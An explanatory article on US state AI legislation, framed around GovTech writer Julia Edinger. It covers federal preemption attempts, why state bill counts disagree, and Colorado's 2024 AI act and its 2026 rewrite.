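# Julia Edinger's reporting on state AI legislation in the United States

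## Julia Edinger, Government Technology and the states' role in AI law

Julia Edinger is a staff writer for *Government Technology*, or GovTech, an American trade publication for people who buy and run technology in state and local government. GovTech's coverage includes state law on artificial intelligence. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, so most of the country's binding AI rules come from state legislatures. These rules range from bans on faked campaign videos to limits on the software state agencies may use to decide who gets benefits.

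According to her GovTech biography, Edinger has a bachelor's degree in English from the University of Toledo, has worked in publishing and media since, and lives in Southern California. GovTech (2021) lists her as a staff writer in the masthead of its October 2021 issue, and *GT Magazine Demo*, a copy of the January 2023 issue, lists her again. She had been there for at least four years by November 2025, when an article appeared under her name.

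That article describes L.A. Found, a Los Angeles County program that uses technology to help find people with Alzheimer's, autism, dementia or other conditions who may wander. Its subject is a good reason not to think of Edinger as a specialist in AI law, though AI bills do come up in her work. With her colleague Ashley Silver, and Jule Pattison-Gordon of the sister magazine Governing, she publicly discussed GovTech's review of 2024, a year of surging AI legislation. But no confirmed byline shows that she wrote a particular article on AI legislation, so this section gives no dated list of such articles and attributes the pieces cited below only to GovTech. Guessing who wrote them would be risky, because a GovTech search listing from early November 2025, which prints writers' names beside many stories, credited two items on state AI projects to "News Staff" and gave no name for several other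 stories.

Searches for her name also return David Edinger, Colorado's chief information officer. In Axios' *How Colorado is making its own rules for AI* (2025), he describes the state's framework for its own use of AI and about fifty approved uses.

### A trade magazine for officials

GovTech belongs to e.Republic LLC, which also publishes Governing, according to *Steve Towns*, Governing's profile of a former GovTech editor. GovTech has a website and a quarterly magazine with the cover line "Solutions for state and local government." The 2026 program in GovTech's *GT26 Editorial Calendar* includes a feature on moving AI past the pilot phase in the winter issue and a set of awards called the AI 50 in the summer issue. Each issue has a deadline for "materials" about a month ahead, presumably for advertisers.

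Advertising is one source of GovTech's income. The site menu on its *Editorial Staff* page also offers events, webinars, papers and sponsored articles. Technology companies presumably want to reach GovTech's readers because they include the officials who sign contracts. GovTech may therefore have customers among the companies regulated by the state AI laws it covers, but this is not evidence that advertisers influence its coverage of any bill.

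The readership probably has more influence on which stories run. A law firm writing about a new AI act explains to corporate clients what a company must do. A state's chief information officer needs to know whether the act requires the agency to write a policy or draw up an AI inventory (a list of the AI systems that government agencies use), and by what date. For example, a recent Texas law bars state and local government from using AI for "social scoring" to grant or deny certain benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?* That provision matters little to most businesses, but agencies that distribute benefits have to follow it.

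GovTech has built a set of interactive maps to meet this need. Its staff searched hundreds of enacted measures in Quorum, a legislative database, along with the publication's own archive and agencies' websites, for rules on the use of AI within governments and in government projects. The most widespread pattern they found was the creation of task forces, councils and working groups. These bodies get little attention in the national argument about AI regulation, but many of GovTech's readers will have to staff them.

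### From bill to law

A state bill counts as introduced once a legislator files it. Some legislatures accept bills before the session opens, which is called pre-filing. A committee then considers the bill and may amend it, approve it or let it die, and most bills die. A bill that the committee approves needs a majority in both chambers (Nebraska has only one), and the chambers must agree on the same text before the bill goes to the governor.

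The governor can sign the bill or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote, but they seldom do. In most states, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after a set number of days. A bill can therefore be passed without being enacted, and headlines often confuse the two. GovTech's *New York May Ban Identity-Concealing Bots From News Sites* (2026) distinguishes them. In June 2026, New York's legislators had approved the Stealth Crawlers Prohibition Act, a bill against deceptive bots that secretly copy news reports, but it still needed the governor's signature.

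State AI laws often take effect months or more than a year after enactment, and legislators can change them in the meantime. Colorado's legislators postponed their 2024 AI act, then repealed and replaced it in 2026. Tallies of AI "measures" can also mislead, because they may count resolutions alongside binding statutes. Louisiana's House Resolution 320, for example, encourages AI training for educators, but it is the act of a single chamber and never goes to the governor.

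The legislative calendar also affects a bill's chances. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page by the bill-tracking firm MultiState. In many of them, a bill that stalls in the first year can come back in the second. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year, so missing a vote there can delay a bill by two years.

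Many of the bills share a vocabulary, and Colorado's 2024 act supplied an influential version of it. The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment of a protected group, or unlawful unequal impact on one, that results from using an automated system. The National Association of Attorneys General's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the act covered "high-risk" systems rather than all software. A system is high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions are those with major effects on a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, health care or government services. The act also split duties between developers, such as a company that builds a program for ranking job applicants, and deployers, such as an employer that uses the program to rank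 them.

Other kinds of bill use the terms "frontier model" and "deepfake". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws often define it by the computing power used to train it. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen.

### Why the states moved first

The simplest explanation for the states' activity is that Congress did not act. AI bills tend to stall there, and automated tools had already reached fields that states have long regulated, such as insurance, hiring and elections. Susarla (2025), in *How states are placing guardrails around AI*, identifies four areas of state activity: government's own use of AI, health care, facial recognition and generative AI. A state can act in at least the first area without anyone's permission, since it is setting rules for its own employees.

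Both parties have been involved in state AI policy. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organization of state legislators, has taken up the issue, and so has the National Conference of State Legislatures, which formed a working group to coordinate approaches. Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* calls the Conference "blue-leaning", although it is officially bipartisan. In 2025, legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills and 40 states enacted some, by the Conference's count in LexisNexis' *Top Issues for State Lawmakers in 2026* (2025).

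### Washington's attempts to stop them

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state AI rules by passing a statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation if a statute gives it the power. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law, and much of what has happened since 2025 follows from that limit.

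The most direct attempt came in that year's federal budget bill. The House version would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate's drafters turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, but on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision. The margin makes preemption look less viable than it was, because senators were voting on one clause in one bill and did not commit themselves to a position on preemption in general.

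The administration soon tried other routes. In its AI action plan, it threatened the federal funding of states with "restrictive" AI laws, according to GovTech's *On AI, States Generally Seek Innovation With Protection* (2025), an article mainly about a Council of State Governments report. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). A draft executive order leaked the same month.

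President Trump signed the order that December. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. The order again used broadband money as leverage. It also called for a legislative proposal to Congress that would not preempt state laws on child safety or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI, an exception that matters to GovTech's readers. The proposal came in 2026 as a National Policy Framework, which urged Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens," as LexisNexis reported.

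State legislators mostly kept pursuing AI bills after the order. By January 13, 2026, about a month later, they had pre-filed or introduced more than 150 in 19 states, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026). Engine, an advocacy group for startups, counted more than 1,500 bills in 45 states for the year in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But federal pressure had some effect. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, cites the federal preemption campaign as one sign of the wider worry about overregulation that led Colorado to reconsider its act.

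At the start of December 2026, the White House was still seeking preemption from Congress, and the states were still writing and enforcing their own AI rules. In November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate potential harms (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*). A sequel to New York's law on frontier models, also under discussion, would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power available to AI companies (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). On December 1, the Computer & Communications Industry Association released a report on the year's expansion of state regulation (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). In *AI Regulation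 in 2026*, a blogger's review of the year, Niparko (2026) sums up the federal side as "Washington Taking Aim", which seems accurate.

### One rule or fifty

The case for a single national rule is mostly about inconsistency. Engine argues that a startup's main problem is that state laws differ from one another, so a firm with customers in twelve states may have twelve separate lists of duties to meet, and a small firm has fewer lawyers to sort them out. The administration also argues that many of the rules are excessive wherever they apply. A strict federal law would fix the inconsistency but wouldn't address this second complaint.

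Engine itself reports that broad, cross-sector frameworks lost ground in 2026 to narrower rules on particular products and uses. Each narrow rule is easier to satisfy, and companies that don't make the products it covers can ignore it. But if fifty legislatures each choose what to regulate, their laws will probably vary more than if they had all adopted the same framework.

The states reply that they had no federal alternative. In May 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium, the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) said that states "have not had the luxury of waiting for federal action". It argued that its members had written AI standards to suit their own needs, and that a bar on enforcing them would undermine public services and data protection. NASCIO seems to have the stronger argument on the moratorium, which would have addressed the complaint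 about inconsistency only by suspending state rules for a decade with no national rule in their place. Its point has less force against the later proposal, at least for agencies' own systems, because the December order required the drafters to leave state laws on those systems alone.

Another claim is that state laws do no economic harm and may even help. According to the GovTech article on the Council of State Governments report, experts believe a varied legal landscape may enable partnerships between states and AI companies, and the Council gives states credit in its index of "AI competitiveness" for introducing legislation to support AI development. The index is weak evidence in this dispute because the Council is an organization of state governments and assumes that such bills make a state more competitive, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

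Neither argument addresses the states' weaker point, which is their ability to carry out the laws they enact. State governments have been quick to appoint AI officers, but many lack the staff, money or authority for the job, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported from a NASCIO survey in *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge*. New York can afford a dedicated enforcement unit, but a smaller state may pass a similar law and assign it to an office that is already busy.

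## Legislative roundups, their sources and their counts

The 2024 podcast with Ashley Silver and Jule Pattison-Gordon is the closest Edinger comes to a confirmed legislative roundup (an article that sums up many states' bills and laws over a session or a year). The three reporters discussed GovTech's year-in-review issue. According to the episode's notes from Government Technology (2024), lawmakers introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, while agencies formed task forces, appointed executive-level AI leaders and joined coalitions to develop policy. Most jurisdictions still lacked "fully mature frameworks" and had to catch up with employees and residents who were already using AI tools.

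The notes don't make clear which reporter made which point, and they contain no exact total of bills or test of what makes a framework mature. BSA (2024), a trade group for business software companies, was more specific about the task forces, reporting that 33 states created one or directed an existing committee to study AI. The finding about maturity has held up fairly well, since the survey of state AI officers that Fox-Sowell reported two years later found many of them short of staff, money and authority. But the finding mostly concerns governments' rules for their own use of AI. A state could have excellent internal rules and no law on what companies may do, or the reverse.

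The introduction to Government Technology's *Year in Review 2024* issue (2024) opens with "Ed", an AI chatbot that advised students. The Los Angeles school district launched it in March 2024, then had to shut it down because the company behind it was in severe financial distress.

Edinger's own article in the issue, *State and Local Govts Boost Accessibility in Digital Services* (2024), is mainly about an April 2024 Justice Department rule that requires state and local governments to make their digital services usable by people with disabilities. She quotes Ashley Bloom, the first chief IT accessibility officer in Massachusetts, on why such a post needs influence at the executive level. Near the end, Edinger describes the work of the U.S. Access Board, the federal accessibility agency, and warns that AI can produce discriminatory results when data sets underrepresent people with disabilities.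 Colorado's legislators had tried to address this problem that spring, calling it algorithmic discrimination, but the only Colorado law in her article concerns accessibility standards for state agencies. Her title in the author line is senior staff writer.

Edinger has no confirmed byline on a GovTech roundup of AI bills for 2023, 2025 or 2026. The 2024 review ran in a November/December issue. The magazine's 2026 calendar lists four issues, none of which is a year in review, and the November issue is devoted to frameworks for IT leadership.

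GovTech's interactive maps come closer to a running roundup. Data reporter Nikki Davidson presents them in Government Technology's *Is Your Government AI-Ready*. The only outside expert she names is Erin Mills, chief marketing officer of Quorum, which sells the bill-tracking database that GovTech's staff searched to make the maps. Mills describes a surge in AI legislation in 2024 and widespread concern that the federal government is moving slowly. She is probably right about the surge, but she was unlikely to play it down, given what her company sells.

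### The Council of State Governments' scan

GovTech's closest thing to a roundup for 2025 was its article on a state-by-state scan of AI policy by the Council of State Governments (CSG). The article has no confirmed byline. It probably dates from November 2025, because it mentions the draft executive order that leaked that month. GovTech reported that, by CSG's count, states and territories had proposed 252 AI measures in 2025 and only 12 states had not yet enacted AI legislation. The article gives eight measures as examples and describes most of them as if they were law, but only four were clearly binding statutes when it appeared.

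| Measure | Subject, as GovTech describes it | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | Consumer protection | Enacted in 2024, extended in 2025 |
| Texas Senate Bill 1964 | Government use of AI | Enacted in 2025 |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Consent for commercial use of biometric data | Enacted in 2025, to take effect in January 2026 |
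| North Dakota House Bill 1167 | Disclaimers on political media | Enacted in 2025 |
| Louisiana House Resolution 320 | AI training for educators | Resolution of one chamber, not a law |
| California Assembly Bill 502 | Malicious AI media in elections | Introduced in 2025, enactment unconfirmed |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 | Protection for whistleblowers | Introduced, pending |
| North Carolina House Bill 970 | Software that sets rents | Introduced, pending |

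The Michigan bill is the most misleading case. GovTech cites it as an example of "legislative protections for whistleblowers" without saying that it was still pending, so a reader could easily conclude that AI workers in Michigan already had those protections.

The figure of 12 states is also odd. New York University researchers found that 41 states enacted AI laws in 2024 alone, which would leave at most nine that had never enacted one. CSG may define an AI law more narrowly than they do, or the 12 may be states that enacted none in 2025. The second explanation fits the count by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which found that 38 states adopted or enacted AI measures that year, leaving 12 that didn't. The GovTech article doesn't settle the matter, and it gives neither CSG's definition of an AI measure nor the date CSG stopped counting.

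CSG's index of "AI competitiveness" has seven indicators:

- AI legislation introduced to support development
- the number of firms on Forbes' list of the top 50 AI companies
- how much venture capital local startups attract
- how many data centers the state has
- how much electricity it generates in a year
- its capacity for cloud computing
- the share of jobs that require AI skills

Legislation is the easiest of these indicators for a legislator to change, since introducing a bill costs far less than building a data center. GovTech describes the indicator inconsistently. It first says that only bills supporting AI development count, but a sentence later it says that the number of AI-related measures in general counts in a state's favor. Under the second description, a state could improve its standing by introducing bills to restrict AI, which CSG surely didn't intend.

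### Why the totals disagree

The trackers disagree about 2024 as well. MultiState counted 635 AI bills, of which 99, or about 16 percent, became law. BSA counted nearly 700, up from under 200 in 2023. A week before BSA published that figure, Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024) reported that BSA had counted at least 407 bills in 41 states. In a memo answering a committee's questions that October, Kentucky legislative staff gave a total of 479 (Kentucky Legislature, 2024). The NYU researchers' figure was 107.

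The NYU figure counts laws rather than bills. *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, covers 238 technology laws in 46 states. Of those, 107 deal with AI, according to LexisNexis' *States Enact Slew of Tech Legislation in 2024* (2024), so the right comparison is with MultiState's 99, which is close.

BSA's two figures probably differ because of timing. Legislators introduce most of their bills in the first months of the year, and "at least 407" looks like an early tally that stayed in circulation after BSA had a larger one. The Kentucky memo may also use an incomplete count, since some legislatures were still in session when the staff wrote it.

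Differing definitions explain much of the remaining variation in the counts. MultiState's *What Is AI* points out that states have no common legal definition of artificial intelligence. Some definitions cover any system that simulates human intelligence, while others cover only software that makes certain decisions. Some legislators write "automated system" instead. A tracker that searches for "artificial intelligence" will miss some of those bills, and one that searches for "automated" will pick up bills on much older technology. When a senator asked the Kentucky staff to draft a definition, they replied that it had to be broad enough to last as the technology changed and specific enough to set AI apart from other technologies.

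People who track AI bills also have to decide whether to include resolutions, budget bills with a single paragraph on AI, and identical bills introduced in both chambers. Counts also depend on the period covered. *State-Level Digital Transformation Policy Scan* (2024), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, lists 894 AI bills and 126 enacted ones since 2019. BSA's figures for 2023 and 2024 alone add up to nearly as many bills. The Beeck Center probably used a narrower definition, since legislators are unlikely to have introduced almost no AI bills from 2019 to 2022.

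These differences make it risky to combine figures from two trackers. Dividing NYU's 107 laws by the 407 bills in Bloomberg Law puts the share of AI bills that became law in 2024 at 26 percent. Using BSA's later total of nearly 700 bills puts it at about 15 percent. MultiState's 16 percent is more reliable because MultiState counted both the bills and the laws by the same rules.

The counts for 2025 vary more widely. CSG's total was 252. MultiState counted 1,136 bills, 136 of which became law, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the conservative legislators' group, found more than 1,000 bills and 118 laws, according to Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation*. The Cato Institute reported that NCSL also found more than 1,000 bills, and about 100 measures adopted or enacted.

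CSG's count is the outlier. NCSL found more than 250 AI bills on health care alone, about as many as CSG counted on all subjects, so CSG must have left out a large share of what NCSL includes. It may have counted only bills mainly about AI, or only those that had made some progress, but this is a guess. GovTech's readers could not have known that other trackers had totals four times as high.

Some trackers are deliberately narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) covers only measures that affect the private sector, and law firm Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists only enacted laws. A lawyer advising a company may find either more useful than a list of a thousand bills, most of which failed.

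### What a count is good for

A count can show a trend if one tracker uses the same method every year. Between 2024 and 2025, MultiState's count of AI bills rose by 79 percent and its count of AI laws by 37 percent, so the share of bills enacted fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent. If MultiState's method stayed the same, legislators became much more interested in AI.

A count is a much worse measure of how heavily states regulate. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) reports that only 26 of the year's laws contain broad mandates for the private sector. That is about a fifth of the laws and 2 percent of the bills. The other laws mostly address specific harms.

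Three cases in Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) show how counts of AI bills and laws can mislead. Utah enacted two bills in 2025 that extended its AI act to 2027 and narrowed one of its disclosure requirements. They add two to a count of AI laws, though they reduced companies' obligations. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced a broad bill on high-risk systems and later a much-reduced version, so one legislator's revised proposal can count as two bills. Virginia's legislators passed a bill on algorithmic discrimination, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. A simple tally of bills and laws doesn't distinguish it from a bill that never had a hearing.

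People who cite the totals tend to choose the one that suits their argument. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence of a "patchwork" that called for federal preemption. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that defends the states' role, responded with MultiState's counts of 136 laws and 26 broad mandates. MultiState's counts are better evidence of present burdens, because companies don't have to comply with bills that died. Sacks' number has some relevance, since companies spend money tracking bills that might pass, but it greatly overstates how much law there is.

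### Who supplies the numbers

Roundups depend on a small group of organizations for their information, and most of these have a stake in the debate. Legislators' associations are the most common. NCSL does careful research, and it also calls itself an "advocate for the interests of the states" in the description printed with *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a report by Hooshidary, Canada and Clark. CSG has a similar interest. ALEC wants a "light-touch" policy and urges legislators to rely on existing laws. Although the associations disagree about what states should do, ALEC's totals for 2025 are close to NCSL's, which is some evidence that both counts are accurate.

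State technology officials speak mostly through NASCIO, their national association. They know best what a new law requires of an agency, but they also want more authority, staff and money. A survey in which AI officers report a shortage of all three helps their case.

GovTech's CSG article takes its findings from CSG, and the only outside statement it quotes is NASCIO's. Soon afterward, both organizations joined NCSL and two groups representing cities in a statement against President Trump's order on state AI laws. According to Route Fifty's *AI preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders* (2026), they wrote that the order "risks weakening protections for Americans" and called for an intergovernmental working group on AI. This doesn't make CSG's findings false, but readers of an article about state authority over AI heard only from organizations that were defending it. A startup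 with customers in several states, or a tenant whose landlord uses rent-setting software, would have offered a different view.

Industry groups have the opposite interest. In its report on 2026, which Jones summarized, the Computer & Communications Industry Association covers chatbots, watermarks, digital replicas and safety rules, and warns that broad definitions and liability provisions will have unintended consequences. It calls for balanced policies that deal with real risks and protect innovation. Megan Stokes, the association's state policy director, went further in an accompanying statement and called "a consistent national approach" essential. BSA made a milder complaint in 2024, that policymakers had not yet settled on one model of regulation. Trade groups read bills closely because their members may have to obey them, so they often describe a bill's requirements well, but their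 predictions of harm deserve more caution.

Advocacy groups also publish roundups. The digital rights organization EFF (2025) based its review of 2024 on the NYU report and its own lobbying in state legislatures. The university researchers have the least obvious stake in the legislation, but many readers see their numbers through groups with a larger stake.

Reusing the same counts makes the evidence look broader than it is, because articles that agree on a total may all rely on one source. NYU's count appears in LexisNexis and informed EFF's review, MultiState's appears in the Institute for Family Studies' memo, and NCSL's appears in Cato's article.

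### The same events in other publications

StateScoop and Route Fifty, two news sites that compete with GovTech for government readers, covered some of the same topics. StateScoop's *States are racing to legislate AI as the tech outpaces federal action* is about the same CSG report. Both StateScoop and GovTech repeat CSG's claim that AI has become a top legislative priority for states. StateScoop's headline and opening focus on states that won't wait for the federal government, while GovTech leads with states that want both innovation and protection. GovTech adds that state rules can help clarify "the rules of the road for government service providers", meaning the vendors who read and advertise in the magazine. GovTech's framing is arguably more informative, because describing a race emphasizes speed without explaining anything about the laws.

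Route Fifty covered 2024 better than the notes to GovTech's podcast did. *After AI’s busy 2024, expect more of the same next year* (2024) focuses on Colorado and California and reports that their legislation worried businesses and both states' governors. It warns that rules seen as heavy-handed will remain unpopular. The podcast notes don't mention this conflict and present the main problem as a lag, with governments still building frameworks for tools already in use. That is useful to an agency's chief information officer, but a reader who wanted to know whether the new laws would last learned more from Route Fifty. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill within months, Texas narrowed its bill, and Colorado replaced its act in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum found the same shift across the country in 2025, from broad frameworks to narrower rules based on disclosure.

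Forecasts of legislative activity have a mixed record. Bloomberg Law's observers expected state activity to accelerate in 2025, and it did. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) suggested that the Trump administration's opposition might lead some Republican-led states to slow down in 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. That December, the Computer & Communications Industry Association found that legislators had introduced AI bills in nearly every state with a session that year.

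NYU's researchers may still have been partly right, because a national total can rise while Republican-led states slow down. The four states that the association lists among the most active on AI guardrails (California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York) are all under Democratic control. Only a count broken down by party control would show whether that happened.

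## Rules for companies in Colorado and California

Edinger has no confirmed byline on a story about any of the main state AI laws for companies. Government Technology covered the most troubled of them, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, after Governor Jared Polis postponed it in August 2025. Its article *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation* quotes Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the act, who said that consumers "want us to do something on AI". It also quotes a coalition of more than 50 civil society groups, but nobody from business. The coalition said that further delay would reward "intransigence" in the talks between companies and public interest groups.

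Most of the article is now out of date. It gives June 30, 2026 as the act's starting date and treats its duties as settled, but legislators repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The passage on the "AI Sunshine Act" was confusing from the beginning. GovTech writes that this bill kept the original protections intact and had the coalition's support. The bill was introduced to simplify those protections, and by the time Polis signed it, it only changed the starting date. The coalition presumably supported the earlier version, since it attacked the delay in its statement.

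### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's act *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment, so a company could have broken the law without meaning to treat anyone differently.

Developers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the act presumed that a developer had done so if it met certain requirements, such as giving deployers a statement with specified information about the system. The attorney general could still try to rebut this presumption by proving that the developer had not used reasonable care.

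Deployers also owed reasonable care. They had to run a risk management program and complete regular impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data and discrimination risks. They had to notify people before using a high-risk system to make a decision about them. If the decision was adverse, they had to explain it and, as Orrick's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes, give the person a chance to correct the data and appeal to a human reviewer.

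The act applied to many companies. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) noted in a policy brief that it had no general size threshold of the kind found in state privacy laws, though deployers with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from some of the paperwork. A company that substantially modified a system it had bought, and so created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, also counted as a developer. The act exempted some ordinary tools, such as spreadsheets and spell-checkers. Only the attorney general could enforce it.

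### The governor's doubts and the rewrite

Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, and told legislators in a letter that day that he had "reservations". Mayer Brown's *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024) reports that he urged them to fine-tune it so that it would not hamper new technology. According to Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*, he argued that the federal government was better placed to protect consumers from discrimination by AI. Governors do not usually sign a law while arguing that another government should have written it, and his letter gave the act's opponents a good reason to keep negotiating.

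The negotiations failed in August 2025, at a special session that Polis had called. Governing's *Inside the Controversy Over Colorado’s AI Law* (2025), by Jule Pattison-Gordon, is a better account than GovTech's article because it quotes both sides. The main dispute was over who should pay when a tool discriminates. The Sunshine Act would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable if a deployer used the tool as designed. Joint and several liability generally means that a victim can collect the full amount from either one. Titone said smaller Colorado firms were willing to accept some liability, but that it was "a nonstarter" for the large technology companies. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said a few days was too short to settle such a complex legal question.

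Colorado legislators gave up on revising the state's AI law in the special session on August 25, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Three days later, Polis signed a bill that moved the law's starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) explains that the delay was meant to give legislators time to make substantive changes in the 2026 session.

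Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act in April 2026, according to Mills' *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). A task force of developers, deployers and consumers that Polis convened had recommended a new framework, which became Senate Bill 26-189. The Senate took the final vote at 1:30 a.m. on May 12, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026), and Polis signed the bill two days later. The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026) quotes him calling it "a model for the rest of the country".

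The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, and it drops "high-risk" and "algorithmic discrimination" as organizing ideas. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) describes the change as a shift from broad governance and impact assessments to disclosures, explanations, correction and human review.

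In July 2026, two months after Colorado repealed the old act, a Trump administration proposal singled out the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The same month, AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, still listed the old act, SB 24-205, as enacted, but gave the new act's starting date.

### What a rejected applicant could demand

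Suppose a woman applies for a job at a large company in Denver, and the company rejects her without an interview after software ranks her near the bottom. The table shows what she could have demanded under the 2024 act and what she could demand under the new one if this happens after January 1, 2027. The deadlines in the right-hand column come from *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the new act.

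| | 2024 act (never took effect) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice that the company uses a high-risk AI system | Notice that the company uses automated decision-making technology |
| After the rejection | The reasons, including the software's contribution and the data it used | Within 30 days, a plain-language explanation of the decision and the software's role |
| If her data is wrong | Correction | Correction |
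| If she disagrees | An appeal, with human review where technically feasible | "Meaningful human review" and reconsideration |
| The company's own checks | Risk management program and impact assessments | Record-keeping, but no impact assessment |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

The applicant's own rights hardly change. The bigger loss is the company's checks, and Governing's example of Amazon shows why they matter. Amazon built recruiting software that learned from years of applications in a male-dominated field, and it began to score resumes lower if they contained the word "women's". An applicant who received an explanation might have learned that the software gave her a low score, but she could not have seen from her own case that it did the same to other women. An impact assessment covers the whole system,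 so it is more likely to find such a pattern. But companies would have written their own assessments, and Amazon found the problem without any Colorado law, so it is hard to know how much discrimination the assessments would have prevented.

An applicant cannot sue under either act, but she can still sue under ordinary employment discrimination law. According to 葉, the 2026 act divides liability in state discrimination suits between developers and deployers in proportion to fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as intended. This is better for developers than the joint liability they rejected in 2025. It is probably worse for an applicant if the developer at fault has gone out of business, because she may be unable to collect its share from the employer.

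Her rights also depend on whether the ranking "materially influenced" her rejection. If a recruiter read every application and barely looked at the ranking, the act may not apply. The attorney general's office has been trying to set the threshold by regulation, and in August it asked for comments on a lower and a higher option.

### The dispute over discrimination rules

Business groups have mostly argued that Colorado's rules are vague, expensive and too quick to take effect. Crenshaw (2026) makes this case for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw replies that the promise doesn't bind future enforcement, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date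 companies must comply. He also complains that the state has published no cost estimate and that its draft presumption about material influence goes beyond the statute. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar objections from technology and banking groups.

The complaint about timing seems fair for the detailed rules, since the state was still holding hearings on them in late October. It is weaker for the act itself, because companies have known its main duties since May and many had been preparing for a stricter law since 2024.

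Consumer groups want more protection, and they want it sooner. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology told *Governing* that the 2025 delay left people unprotected from systems already in use. In May 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, noted in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the rewrite repealed significant parts of the act and postponed it again. In October, EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, in asking for stronger rules under the new act.

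The two sides disagree most about whether AI needs its own discrimination rules. One bill at the 2025 special session would have required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, but otherwise mainly confirmed that existing civil rights and consumer law applied. Existing law would be enough if victims could use it, but a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has little reason to suspect that it discriminated against her. The new act addresses this problem fairly directly by requiring notice and an explanation.

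Polis's objection that the 2024 act punished unintentional discrimination is less convincing, at least for hiring. American employment law has recognized unintentional discrimination since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and the Colorado definition covered only "unlawful" impact. His complaint about a "complex compliance regime" is much stronger, because the compliance work and the duties on developers were new.

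### Narrower laws in Utah and Texas

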